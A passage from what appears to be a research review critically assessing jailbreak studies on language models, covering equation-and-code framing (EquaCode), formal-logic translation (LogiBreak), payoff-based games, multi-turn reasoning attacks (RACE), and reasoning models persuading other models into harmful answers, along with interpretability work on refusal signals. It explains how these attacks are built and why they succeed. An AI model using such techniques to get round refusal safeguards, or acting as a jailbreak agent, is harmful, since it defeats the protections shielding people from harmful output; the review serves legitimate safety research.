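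The bread version of the equation might be "flour + x = a loaf", where x is the method. This isn't mathematics in any useful sense, because there is no rule for adding flour to a method. Algebra can only rearrange the equation to "x = a loaf − flour", which doesn't explain how to make the loaf. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes just rearranged the terms of their equations without supplying any steps. To give a harmful answer, a model has to ignore the algebra and understand the request behind it.

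In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues sent each of the 520 AdvBench requests to the target model once. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. In the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, they report average success rates of 91.19% on OpenAI's GPT models and 97.62% on five other recent models.

The averages depend heavily on which models they include. The 91.19% figure covers five GPT models. The 2025 version also gives a result for Llama 3.1 405B, where the attack succeeded only 17.9% of the time. Including that model lowers the average to 79.0%, and adding four newer models raises it to 87.0%. Llama 3.1 405B also resisted the 16 other attacks in the comparison, the most successful of which worked 27.5% of the time.

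Whether counting only perfect scores is strict depends on how the judge uses its scale. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) tested different cutoffs on answers to another attack. On a five-point scale, the success rate was 1.3% when only the top score counted and 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted. On a scale from 0 to 10, the cutoff made little difference because the judge gave mostly 0s and 10s. If GPT-4 also gave few middle scores, Liang and colleagues' requirement of a 10 was less strict than it sounds.

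In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced published attacks and got a 96.0% success rate for EquaCode on GPT-4o, higher than the 87.1% Liang and colleagues had reported. When they tested ten models with the same judge, the rates ranged from 2% to 100%, so an average is a poor guide to how well the attack will work on any particular model.

### The equation and the code

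Liang and colleagues also tested the two halves of EquaCode separately, using 50 AdvBench requests and six models. As a control, they asked the models in ordinary language to break the request down into steps. This succeeded 17.3% of the time on average. The equation alone reached 44.7%, the code alone 65.7%, and the two together 87.3%.

The code therefore had the larger effect. On GPT-4-Turbo, prompts with the code succeeded 98% of the time with or without the equation. But the equation also had an effect, beating the ordinary-language control by 27 percentage points on average and on five of the six models. The exception was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which already answered 76% of the requests in the control. On the other five models, the control averaged only 5.6%, so asking for a breakdown into steps doesn't by itself explain the attack's success.

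Liang and colleagues describe the combination of equation and code as more than the sum of its parts, but its measured effect was slightly less than the sum. Compared with the control, the equation added 27.3 points and the code 48.3, which sum to 75.7 before rounding, while the combination added 70.0. This test is a little unfair to the combination, because success rates can't go above 100% and the code left almost no room for improvement on GPT-4-Turbo.

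The best evidence for their claim comes from GPT-4o-mini, where the control never succeeded, the equation alone succeeded 16% of the time, the code alone 26%, and the two combined 74%. The combination succeeded on 16 more of the 50 requests than the sum of the two separate results. On GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, it beat the sum by only two or three requests, and on the other three models it fell short.

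Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, so the results can be roughly compared. Their reformulated requests succeeded between 50% and 70% of the time, depending on the encoding and test set, while requests written as sums succeeded 30.2% of the time on HarmBench and 22.0% on JailbreakBench. EquaCode's equation alone did no better than those sums. The full EquaCode attack, which leaves the request readable, succeeded on 81.4% of the 520 AdvBench requests, a higher rate than any of the reformulations. This shows that a readable request can still succeed very often, but not that EquaCode is stronger, because the test sets and judges differ.

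In comparing notation with reformulation, Zhang and colleagues showed that adding symbols usually isn't enough, but they didn't show that a request has to be hidden. Both successful approaches require the target to produce something missing, either the solution to a problem or the unfinished part of a program, while scattered symbols add no such task to the original request.

Liang and colleagues think such tasks draw the model's attention away from the harm. They tried to measure this by calculating how strongly each word in a prompt influenced the output. For a plain request about hacking, the harmful words had the most influence. In the rewritten versions, words such as "equation", "code" and "steps" became more influential. This fits the competing objectives explanation, but the evidence has much the same weakness as MathPrompt's embeddings. The calculation requires access to a model's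 internals, which OpenAI doesn't provide for the GPT models that make up most of the main results. They also illustrate the calculation with only one harmful request.

Larger comparisons give some support to the idea that structure matters more than disguise. In the MLCommons test, Maple and colleagues tried 11 attacks on eight open-weight models. Role play and templates led to unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, character tricks, small text changes and direct attempts to override the rules were between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the 11.1% for plain requests. Maple and colleagues caution that some low scores may come from models failing to decode the message. Fang and colleagues compared five kinds of disguise and found that formal formats had the highest average success rate, at 66.0%.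 But that group contained only three attacks, and EquaCode was the only one that used equations.

*Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) came closer to measuring the effect of the reasoning task separately from the effect of hiding words. It tested an attack that frames the request as reasoning backwards from an outcome to its explanation and masks some of the words with symbols. Removing the framing consistently reduced the attack's success, with an especially large effect on Qwen 2.5 7B. Masking had a large effect on Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 8B but little effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo or Qwen 2.5 7B.

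## Requests translated into formal logic

Peng and colleagues compared requests rewritten by LogiBreak, their logic-based attack, with plain requests surrounded by the same text. The tests of mathematical encodings lacked this control. They think the attack works because of a version of mismatched generalisation. The control is convincing, but the explanation rests on assumptions that other experiments only partly support.

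### From request to formula

Peng and colleagues began with the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They translated these into Chinese, Dutch, Japanese and Spanish with machine translation rather than language models, which tend to refuse to translate harmful text or do it unreliably. GPT-3.5 then turned each version into first-order logic, guided by a few examples, and bilingual volunteers corrected the results. The back-translation scores of about 0.9 suggest that the formulas kept most of the meaning. The annotators who checked the formulas also agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.90 in every language (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

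For a bread recipe, the formula might be:

∃m (Method(m) ∧ Produces(m, Loaf))

The formula means that there is a method that produces a loaf. Replying "True" would be correct but unhelpful, because the person asking wants an example of m, which is a recipe. LogiBreak therefore adds a short phrase before the formula to present the request as academic work, and an instruction after it to ask for something concrete. The predicates in the bread formula are ordinary words, so its subject is clear. Peng and colleagues likewise describe their translated requests as readable, so LogiBreak doesn't depend on hiding the subject.

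### Three judges and three success rates

The main experiment covered six models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. A keyword judge and two language models, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, labelled the answers.

| Judge | Plain, one attempt | Logic, one attempt | Plain, five attempts | Logic, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 9.7% | 70.0% | 17.0% | 84.3% |
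| Llama 3 70B | 0.5% | 63.7% | 2.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4 | 1.3% | 41.8% | 3.6% | 64.0% |

(The 17.0% looks like a small slip, since the figures for the six models average 16.3%.)

With five attempts, requests translated into formal logic succeed at least 60 percentage points more often than plain requests, whether a keyword rule or GPT-4 judges the answers. The measured rate of harmful answers, however, depends heavily on the judge. In about a fifth of cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase, so it passed the keyword rule, but GPT-4 did not rate it a success. This would happen if the model discussed the formula without giving harmful instructions.

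The judges can't be ranked consistently from lenient to strict, though. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, with one attempt per request, the Llama judge counted 67% of the logical requests as successes and the keyword rule only 59%. The Llama judge must have rated some answers as harmful even though they contained a refusal phrase, as can happen when a model apologises and then complies.

The two language-model judges also change places from one language to another. These are the averages for five models, without DeepSeek-R1, after five attempts:

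| Language of the request | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 66.4% | 87.8% |
| Dutch | 90.6% | 96.0% |
| Japanese | 95.0% | 53.0% |
| Spanish | 93.8% | 82.2% |

GPT-4 gave a higher rate than the Llama judge in Chinese and a far lower one in Japanese. This may be partly because Peng and colleagues also translated the judges' instructions, using GPT-3.5 and checking the results by hand. They attribute the high rates in Dutch and Spanish to a shortage of safety data in those languages. That is doubtful for Spanish, which is one of the most widely used languages, and the Llama judge gave its highest rate in Japanese. Peng and colleagues do not report rates for plain requests in the same languages, so it is unclear how much of the 96.0% in Dutch is due to the logical form rather than the language.

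With GPT-4 as the judge, four extra attempts raised the success rate only from 41.8% to 64.0%. If every request were equally likely to succeed each time, the rate would have reached about 93%. Either some requests fail every time, or the models gave much the same answer on each attempt.

### The plain request in the same framing

In the ablation, Peng and colleagues took LogiBreak apart to see which pieces mattered. They put the original request back in place of the formula and left the academic phrase and the closing instruction as they were. Separately, they kept the formula and dropped the academic phrase. The rates below are averages for the same five models, again with five attempts per request:

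| What the model received | Keyword rule | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request on its own | 12% | 1% |
| Plain request in LogiBreak's framing | 14% | 2% |
| Logic without the academic phrase | 76% | 70% |
| Full LogiBreak | 82% | 81% |

The framing by itself adds one or two points. Replacing the plain request with a formula adds nearly 70 points under the keyword rule and nearly 80 under the Llama judge. The academic phrase helps, but most of the effect remains without it.

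MathPrompt and the later test of six encodings did not establish how much of the effect came from the instruction to make the solution concrete. In LogiBreak, adding a similar instruction to a plain request had almost no effect. The wording and the attack differ, so this result may not hold for mathematical prompts, but it makes the instruction a much less likely explanation for their effect.

The control shows that the translation into logic matters, but not which part of it, because replacing a sentence with a formula changes several things at once. The formula uses unfamiliar symbols and states that something exists instead of asking for it, and GPT-3.5 may have chosen milder words for the predicates than the original request used. A simple test for milder wording would be to send the target models the English back-translations that Peng and colleagues had already made to check the meaning.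 If the models refused those, milder wording couldn't explain the effect. The ablation also has no condition without the closing instruction, so the formula may need that instruction to work, even though the instruction achieves little by itself.

### The argument from mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues based the idea of mismatched generalisation on the observation that pretraining covers far more text, and far more kinds of text, than safety training does. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Large models learn Base64 during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it, but developers had probably never trained them to refuse such instructions. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered encoded requests that they refused in plain English.

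Peng and colleagues put formal logic in the place of Base64. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Models learn to refuse from examples in natural language.
2. Requests in formal logic lie outside those examples.
3. Models understand formal logic well enough to answer such requests.
4. Refusal doesn't extend to inputs outside its training examples, even where understanding does.
5. A model will therefore answer a request in logic that it would refuse in plain language.

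They also argue that refusal training teaches models to react to particular sequences of tokens, so a request with unfamiliar tokens can get through even when its meaning hasn't changed.

### What the refusal data contain

Peng and colleagues call the claim that refusal data contain no logic a "reasonable working assumption", based on a survey of earlier datasets. The developers of the six models haven't published their full safety data, so nobody outside can check. Wei and colleagues couldn't check for Base64 either, and wrote only that it was likely absent.

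The assumption also becomes less reliable as attacks become public. Developers such as NVIDIA already train models on known jailbreak techniques, and a developer who reads about LogiBreak can add refusals of harmful requests written as logical formulas to the next training run. An open model with published training data would allow a much better test. Researchers could search the data for logical formulas, train one copy of the model with these refusals and another without them, and see whether only the first copy learns to refuse such requests.

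### Whether models understand the formulas

The evidence that models understand the formulas is much better. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* retested the logic attack on six mostly newer models, with 105 requests and one attempt each. For every answer, a judge recorded whether the model had worked out the task and treated it as the thing to answer, and separately whether it had given harmful help. On plain English requests, the rate of harmful help was below 3% for every model. With logic, the results were:

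| Model | Worked out the task | Gave harmful help | Blocked or empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 52.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 56.2% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.6% | 49.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 96.2% | 24.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1% | 18.1% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.0% | 6.7% | 57.1% |

The low figures for the two Claude models come mostly from blocked or empty outputs. Among the remaining answers, both models missed the task only twice. Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful help in 19 of its 63 answers and Opus 4.5 in 7 of 45, so some of their resistance seems to come from whatever blocked the outputs, not from refusals in the answers.

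A Mistral model assigned these labels, and two people labelled answers independently only for a different condition, in which the requests were in the constructed language Toki Pona. The two columns also aren't independent, because an answer that gives harmful help will nearly always count as having found the task. Still, a recovery rate of around 90% would be hard to explain if the models couldn't read the formulas.

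### Whether refusal stops at the edge of its training

The same results count against the claim that refusal doesn't extend to logic. Qwen3-Max worked out the harmful task 96.2% of the time but gave harmful help only 24.8% of the time, so in roughly seven cases out of ten it worked out the task and withheld the help. GPT-4o did so in about four out of ten. Either these models were trained on refusals of logical requests, or their training to refuse requests in ordinary language partly carried over to logic.

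Peng and colleagues found success rates above 80% for fraud and privacy on every model, and lower rates for sexual content and expert advice. JailbreakBench has only ten requests in each category, so one request moves a rate by 10 points, and a judge may also be less likely to object to legal or medical advice. Peng and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because developers put more effort into refusals for the categories that worry the public most. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with their main argument, because more refusals in plain language could protect a category against logical requests only if refusal carries over from plain language to logic.

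Unfamiliar tokens aren't enough to defeat refusal either. In the test of mathematical encodings, scattering symbols among the words of a request hardly worked better than the plain request, even though it made the text very strange. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, an attack using languages with little training data succeeded at most 17% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. Models may misread such languages, but misreading can't explain the results for the Caesar cipher in *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*. GPT-4o deciphered 96.2% of the tasks and gave harmful help with 2.9%, while Qwen3-Max deciphered 99.0% and helped with none.

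One possible reason is that deciphering a message restores the plain request, while solving a formula doesn't necessarily do so. But in PUZZLED, models often answered the plain requests they had restored from word puzzles. Developers may also have trained newer models on ciphers, which had been a known attack since 2023.

Sometimes an unfamiliar format makes models refuse more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look almost the same, and told the model that the request was encoded. They did this to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which is unusual. In their review of eleven attack papers, LogiBreak was among those that sent no harmless requests through the same transformation. Their measure is the harm gap:

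harm gap = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests

Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests in plain text. With the letters replaced, it refused 99% of both. Much of the change came from the announcement that the text was encoded. When the same announcement came before ordinary text, the model refused 83% of the harmless requests. Mistral 7B refused 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% when they were encoded.

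Some of these refusals weren't real, because the judge was told to count answers that only repeated the request or were irrelevant as refusals. Two other language models checked a sample and found that about half or more of the apparent refusals were answers of this kind. Even so, an input outside the usual training data can clearly fail to produce a helpful answer.

The same measure would be useful for logic. If a model refuses 30% of harmful formulas, it may be recognising harm in those cases, or it may refuse 30% of all formulas. Testing it on harmless formulas, such as the one about bread, would show which is true.

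Zhang, Xu and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an open model with published training stages, through its post-training. On plain requests the harm gap grew from 55 to 80 points, mainly because the model refused fewer harmless ones. On requests with replaced letters the gap grew from 20 to 46 points, so they stayed about 35 points behind plain requests. The logic results would also fit better with refusal training that carries over only partly than with the claim that it doesn't carry over at all.

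### Why understanding might reach further than refusal

A difference in reach between understanding and refusal would make sense if models learned the two separately. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found signs of this in OLMo 3, an open model with saved copies from many stages of training. Researchers often describe what a model represents as directions in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The directions for moral content had almost settled by the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their final pretrained form. Fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees but left them largely intact. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest match in the pretrained model, so post-training had built most of it.

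Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between matched pairs of requests to see what the decision to refuse depended on. The decision followed a narrow signal of harm, and about three quarters of what influenced it lay outside the moral content. A model like this could encode much more about a request than it uses to decide whether to refuse. However, none of the requests were in formal logic, and the swapping experiment used only 42 pairs on one model. A similar test on Llama 3.1 8B suggested that refusal in that model draws on moral content more broadly.

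### Signals of harm and refusal inside the model

Mismatched generalisation could mean that a model fails to register that a formula is harmful, or that it registers the harm and still doesn't refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that registering harm and refusing can occur separately. They found a harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal signal at the end of the whole prompt, after the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

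To check that the harmfulness and refusal signals were different, researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction usually left it at "No". Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, so the model apparently still represented the request as harmful but answered anyway.

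The closest test to LogiBreak used code rather than formal logic. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the refusal and harmfulness signals in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful attack. A role-play attack lowered only the refusal signal, and an attack that rewrote the request persuasively lowered only the harmfulness signal. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, lowered both to about the level of harmless requests. The harmfulness signal partly came back once the model had started writing the harmful answer, but it stayed weaker than in the other attacks.

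If requests written in logic affect models the way requests written in code do, models fail at the first step, recognizing the harm when they read the request. But Chua and colleagues used plain requests both to find their directions and as the standard for comparison. The format alone might therefore explain the drop, as with MathPrompt's similarity scores. Checking this would require testing harmless requests disguised as code.

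In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that wrapped text around requests but didn't translate them. They calculated a harmfulness score from the attention patterns of Llama 3.1 8B for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with and without wrappers. Wrapping lowered the scores of harmful requests much more than those of harmless ones, so the format alone can't explain the whole drop. With wrappers, the chance that a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one fell from 94% to 80%, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 5% to 27%.

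Among the wrapped harmful requests, those that succeeded tended to have lower scores than those that failed. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher score only 22% of the time. This is consistent with models answering when they fail to register harm, but it doesn't show that wrapping produces compliance by lowering the score. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in plain requests, and the size of the drop caused by wrapping was a poor predictor of which requests would succeed.

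Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to find out whether encoding destroys the information about harm or leaves it unused. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on plain requests and applied it to versions with replaced letters. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on all four models, but it had trained on the plain versions of the same requests and could simply recognise them. On requests it hadn't seen, its score fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers withdrew the earlier result, which had seemed to show that the information was intact. The lower scores may indicate that encoding weakens the information, but the researchers don't claim this.

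A similar experiment on logic would need harmful and harmless formulas, a probe tested only on requests it wasn't trained on, and a way to strengthen the harmfulness signal while the model reads a formula. If the model then refused harmful formulas but still answered harmless ones, a weak signal would be a good explanation for LogiBreak's success. If it still answered the harmful ones, the problem would more likely be that the model recognises harm but doesn't refuse as a result.

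## Requests set as games or planned over a conversation

Formulas and proofs look so unlike ordinary requests that it is hard to tell whether a model fails to detect the harm or detects it and answers anyway. Games and conversations can leave the request in plain English, so if models still answer it, unfamiliar notation can't be the whole reason. Competing objectives, the other failure of refusal training that Wei and colleagues described, then becomes a more plausible explanation.

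### When the task outweighs refusal

Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. Most messages, such as a request to sort a shopping list, create no conflict between these aims. But when someone asks the bread model how to bake a loaf, the aims conflict, and the model refuses because training rewarded refusal in exactly that situation. An attacker who can't make the request less harmful can still add reasons for the model to comply.

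Wei and colleagues describe an attack that tells the model how to begin its reply. The instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it. Once the reply has opened agreeably, the model is unlikely to refuse. The harmful part of the message stays readable.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a milder example, in which the attacker says the request is for education or research. Stating a purpose seems to have little effect by itself. For instance, the academic framing in Peng and colleagues' logic attack barely helped when added to plain requests. A game could have a stronger effect because it defines what counts as winning.

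If a jailbreak works because of mismatched generalisation, refusal training has missed a kind of input, and more varied examples should help. Such examples may not be enough when the cause is competing objectives, because a model trained on thousands of refusals of the same request could still answer it if something else in the message influences it more strongly.

### The conjecture about games

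In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects do best as a pair if both stay silent, but each does better individually by betraying the other. Sun and colleagues changed the payoffs so that each player gains by disclosing information, whatever the other player does.

To explain why a model might play along, they borrow an idea from economics called quantal response. It describes players who usually pick the better option but sometimes don't:

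probability of an answer ∝ exp(β × utility of the answer)

Here β is the inverse temperature. When β is 0, every answer is equally likely, and as it grows, the answer with the highest utility wins almost every time. Sun and colleagues split the utility into a safety term and a game term:

utility = value of safety + λ × payoff in the game

The weight λ sets how much the game payoff counts. The riskier of two answers is less safe by Δ_safe but has a game payoff that is higher by Δ_game. Sun and colleagues conjecture that the model will favour the riskier answer whenever λ × Δ_game > Δ_safe. They call this the "template-over-safety flip".

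If only two answers are possible, the probability of the riskier one is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × (Δ_safe − λ × Δ_game)))

Suppose that the safety loss is 1, the payoff advantage is 0.6 and β is 5:

| Weight on the game (λ) | Weighted payoff minus safety loss | Probability of the riskier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | −0.1 | 38% |
| 2 | +0.2 | 73% |

The two answers become equally likely at a weight of about 1.67, but an attack can succeed at a lower weight. At 1.5, the safer answer is still more likely on any single attempt, yet an attacker who makes five independent attempts would get the riskier answer at least once about 91% of the time.

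### Utilities inferred from the behaviour they explain

Nobody has measured the weight or the safety loss in a real model. Researchers see only the answers, and they can rearrange the formula to work out utilities from how often each answer appears. If a model gives the riskier answer 73% of the time, the formula implies that the game outweighed safety by 0.2, while a rate of 38% implies that it fell short by 0.1. Utilities can be chosen this way to fit any result, so no result can count against the formula. The scale of the utilities is also arbitrary, since doubling β has the same effect as doubling both utilities.

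Sun and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They describe the formula as a reinterpretation of the observed behaviour and list the lack of a proof based on the model's internals as a limitation. They say that dividing the utility into safety and game terms gives the formula content, but it does so only if researchers can measure each term without looking at whether the attack worked.

Harmless games could supply one of these measurements. A researcher could ask the model to choose between two seating plans that earn different numbers of points, and measure how strongly the points affect its choice, which gives β × λ. The compliance rate on plain harmful requests gives β × Δ_safe. From these two values, the researcher could predict how often the model will answer a harmful request in a game. With the numbers above and a weight of 1.5, raising the payoff advantage from 0.6 to 0.8 should raise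 the rate of riskier answers from 38% to 73%. If the rate stayed at 38%, that would be evidence against the conjecture.

Models almost never answer the plain requests, which makes the safety loss hard to measure. A model that refuses all 50 could have a true compliance rate anywhere from zero to about 6%, so the test gives only a lower limit on the loss. Measuring the loss well would take many more requests, or an internal measure such as the refusal signals described earlier. The test also assumes that stated points influence a model equally in harmless and harmful games, which may be false.

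### Results on seven models

Sun and colleagues ran the game for up to five rounds per request, with the target model playing both characters and a helper model writing the follow-up messages. GPT-4o judged the answers using two scoring guides, and only the top score counted as a success. These are the rates under the first guide:

| Target model | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100.0% | 96.5% |
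| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5% | 57.5% |

Plain requests succeeded at most 1.4% of the time under this guide. The gap is too large to dismiss, although all seven models are now old and the five rounds gave the attack more chances than a single message would have.

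Sun and colleagues also examined the requests that failed under both scoring guides. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 244 of the 246 failures were explicit refusals. The other six models had 109 failures between them, and only 17 were refusals. In the other 92, the model went along with the game but gave too little detail.

The ablation used GPT-4o-mini and 50 AdvBench requests:

| Version of the attack | First guide | Second guide |
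|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4% | 4% |
| Role play | 60% | 54% |
| Role play and game | 84% | 80% |
| Role play, game and helper model | 100% | 100% |

Most of the improvement over the plain request comes from role play, an older technique that involves no payoffs. Under the first guide, role play adds 56 percentage points, the game 24 and the helper model 16. The game's share is still substantial, at 12 of the 50 requests, but Sun and colleagues are right to call it the main source of improvement only if role play is the starting point.

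Under the first guide, the attack reached 100% with a game based on the Dollar Auction, in which the runner-up also has to pay and so has a reason to keep bidding. It reached 94% with one based on the Keynesian beauty contest, in which players try to predict one another's judgements. Five new stories built around the original game reached between 88% and 100%. The attack therefore doesn't depend on one story or one set of rules. But every version rewarded disclosure, so none of these tests shows that the reward matters.

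A better control would keep the story and the scoring but award points for silence. If the attack's success rate fell below the 60% for role play alone, the payoffs would clearly be influencing the model. If it stayed at 84%, the extra text or the general idea of a contest would be a more likely cause than the payoffs.

Like EquaCode, the game attack can succeed without disguising the request. Sun and colleagues note that their messages carry explicit jailbreak intent, so simple prompt filters detect them well. Chua and colleagues' measurements also fit the competing-objectives explanation, because role play lowered only the refusal signal. However, they tested a different role-play attack on one model, and nobody has made the same measurement during a game.

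### A reasoning task spread over three turns

RACE, the attack by Ying and colleagues, spreads a reasoning task over up to three turns. They describe the conversation as a finite-state machine, a model of something that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. For example, a ticket barrier moves from locked to open when someone inserts a valid ticket.

In RACE, the states are stages of the conversation, and the attacker's messages and the target's replies move it from one to the next:

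- If the reply contains what the attacker wanted, the conversation ends in success.
- If the target answers but hasn't yet given that content, the conversation moves to the next state.
- If the target refuses, the conversation stays in the same state.
- If the turn limit passes without a success, the conversation ends in failure.

In the wedding example, the answer about Rosa moves the conversation to the second state, the answer about Otto moves it to the third, and the answer about Paul completes the seating plan. If the model refuses the question about Otto, the attack is delayed but keeps its progress, because the conversation stays in the second state and the attacker can still build on the answer about Rosa.

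A copy of the target model writes the attacker's messages, so the attack doesn't need a stronger model. Writing these messages requires extra model calls, so the attack takes more computation than the three turns alone.

RACE succeeded on 82% of requests with OpenAI o1 and 92% with DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. These rates come from the 50-request subset of AdvBench, so they correspond to 41 and 46 successes. A difference of five requests is too small to say which model is safer. Ying and colleagues also tested six older models, on the same 50 requests and on 400 from HarmBench:

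| Target model | RACE, AdvBench subset | RACE, HarmBench | TAP, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.0% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 96.0% | 56.3% | 55.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 100.0% | 88.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | 62.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | 86.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 59.5% |
| Average | 91.3% | 66.7% | 54.7% |

TAP, the best of the four rival attacks, searches for a working prompt by trying variations and discarding the weak ones. Plain requests succeeded 2.3% of the time on the AdvBench subset and 12.8% on HarmBench.

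Ying and colleagues write that RACE's lead over its rivals is larger on HarmBench, where it reaches 62.3 points, but that figure comes from the comparison with a much weaker attack. Against TAP, RACE's average lead shrinks from 19 points on the AdvBench subset to 12 on HarmBench, and on Gemma and Qwen it is less than one point. The reasoning task may help a lot on some models and hardly at all on others.

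The researchers also removed each of the three modules that choose and revise the attacker's messages. No removal lowered the success rate by more than 14 points. A more informative test would keep the modules and the three turns but replace the reasoning tasks with ordinary questions. Without that test, the results can't separate the effect of the reasoning tasks from the effect of adapting to each reply in a conversation.

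### Success without formal notation

Ying and colleagues came closer to isolating the kind of task when they compared four types of reasoning. They used three open models and 50 requests, which gives 150 attempts for each type:

| Type of reasoning | Success rate | Successes out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 93.3% | 140 |
| Mathematical | 89.3% | 134 |
| Causal | 86.0% | 129 |
| Symbolic | 85.3% | 128 |

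Symbolic tasks, which require the model to apply abstract rules, did worst, although the gap of 12 successes is modest and the other three types are close together. They should have done best if attacks worked mainly by hiding a request in formal language. Common-sense tasks, which draw on everyday knowledge, had a success rate equal to the average for the standard version of RACE on the same three models.

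So this kind of attack doesn't need formal notation. Notation may still help, because the set theory and logic attacks had to work in a single message, whereas RACE could respond to what the target had already written. The four types also differ in difficulty. Ying and colleagues suggest that common-sense tasks work best because they rely on general knowledge and intuition. A model that loses track of a symbolic puzzle may fail to produce the harmful content without refusing.

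Jailbreaks outside the laboratory also seem to be fairly simple. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared them with ordinary conversations on a broad set of complexity measures and found no significant difference overall. This shows what users try, but gives little evidence about whether more complex attempts would have worked better.

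RACE uses plain language, so strange symbols can't be the cause, but mismatched generalisation still could be. If refusal training consists mostly of single harmful messages, a harmful goal spread over three harmless-looking ones is also an unfamiliar input. The model may equally fail to detect the goal because each question looks innocent. RACE is therefore weaker evidence for competing objectives than the games, where the harmful request is explicit.

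### Long conversations

*MultiBreak* (2026) compared single-message attacks with conversations that had the same harmful aims, and found that the advantage of conversations grew with the number of turns. For the categories where single messages did worst, six turns raised success by up to 44.8%. But the benchmark groups conversations by the number of turns a successful attack needed, so the aims in the six-turn group may be harder to achieve in one message. That would widen the gap even if extra turns had no effect of their own.

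In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models to try to get answers to 70 harmful requests. Three language models, two of which were also targets, scored each reply for harm from 0 to 5. The conversations relied on persuasion and gradual escalation, with no problem to solve, so they aren't recast requests, but they give a clearer view of what the extra turns do.

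The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairings reached the maximum score at any point, so each request had about 360 chances to succeed. The rates for individual targets, which combine the four persuaders, are more informative. They ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, no target reached the maximum score on more than 4.28% of them.

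Every persuader had ten turns, but across all nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 obtained the maximum score on 90% of requests and Qwen3 235B on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan or began trying to prevent a jailbreak.

Harm scores stayed high or kept rising when Grok 3 Mini was the persuader, because it kept asking for more detail. They tended to fall after a peak when DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash was the persuader, because these models thanked the target, summarised its answers or withdrew. The fall mostly reflects a change in the questions and doesn't mean that the target had become more careful.

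*PAST2HARM* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall but explains it differently. In its attack on models that handle images as well as text, harm peaked at around the sixth turn and then declined, and some conversations ended with the model arguing against the harmful aim. The paper attributes this to a recovery in the target's safety behaviour. Sending the same late messages after a shorter conversation would help to show whether the decline came from a change in the target or in the questions.

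In *SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn attacks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of planning from that of length. They compared organised attacks with matched increases in conversation length or number of queries, and found evidence that organisation mattered more. Their experiments covered only attacks within a single conversation, so the finding may not hold for attacks that split a request across several. They classify RACE as task decomposition, in which each turn asks for a harmless-looking part of a harmful request.

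### Which turns matter

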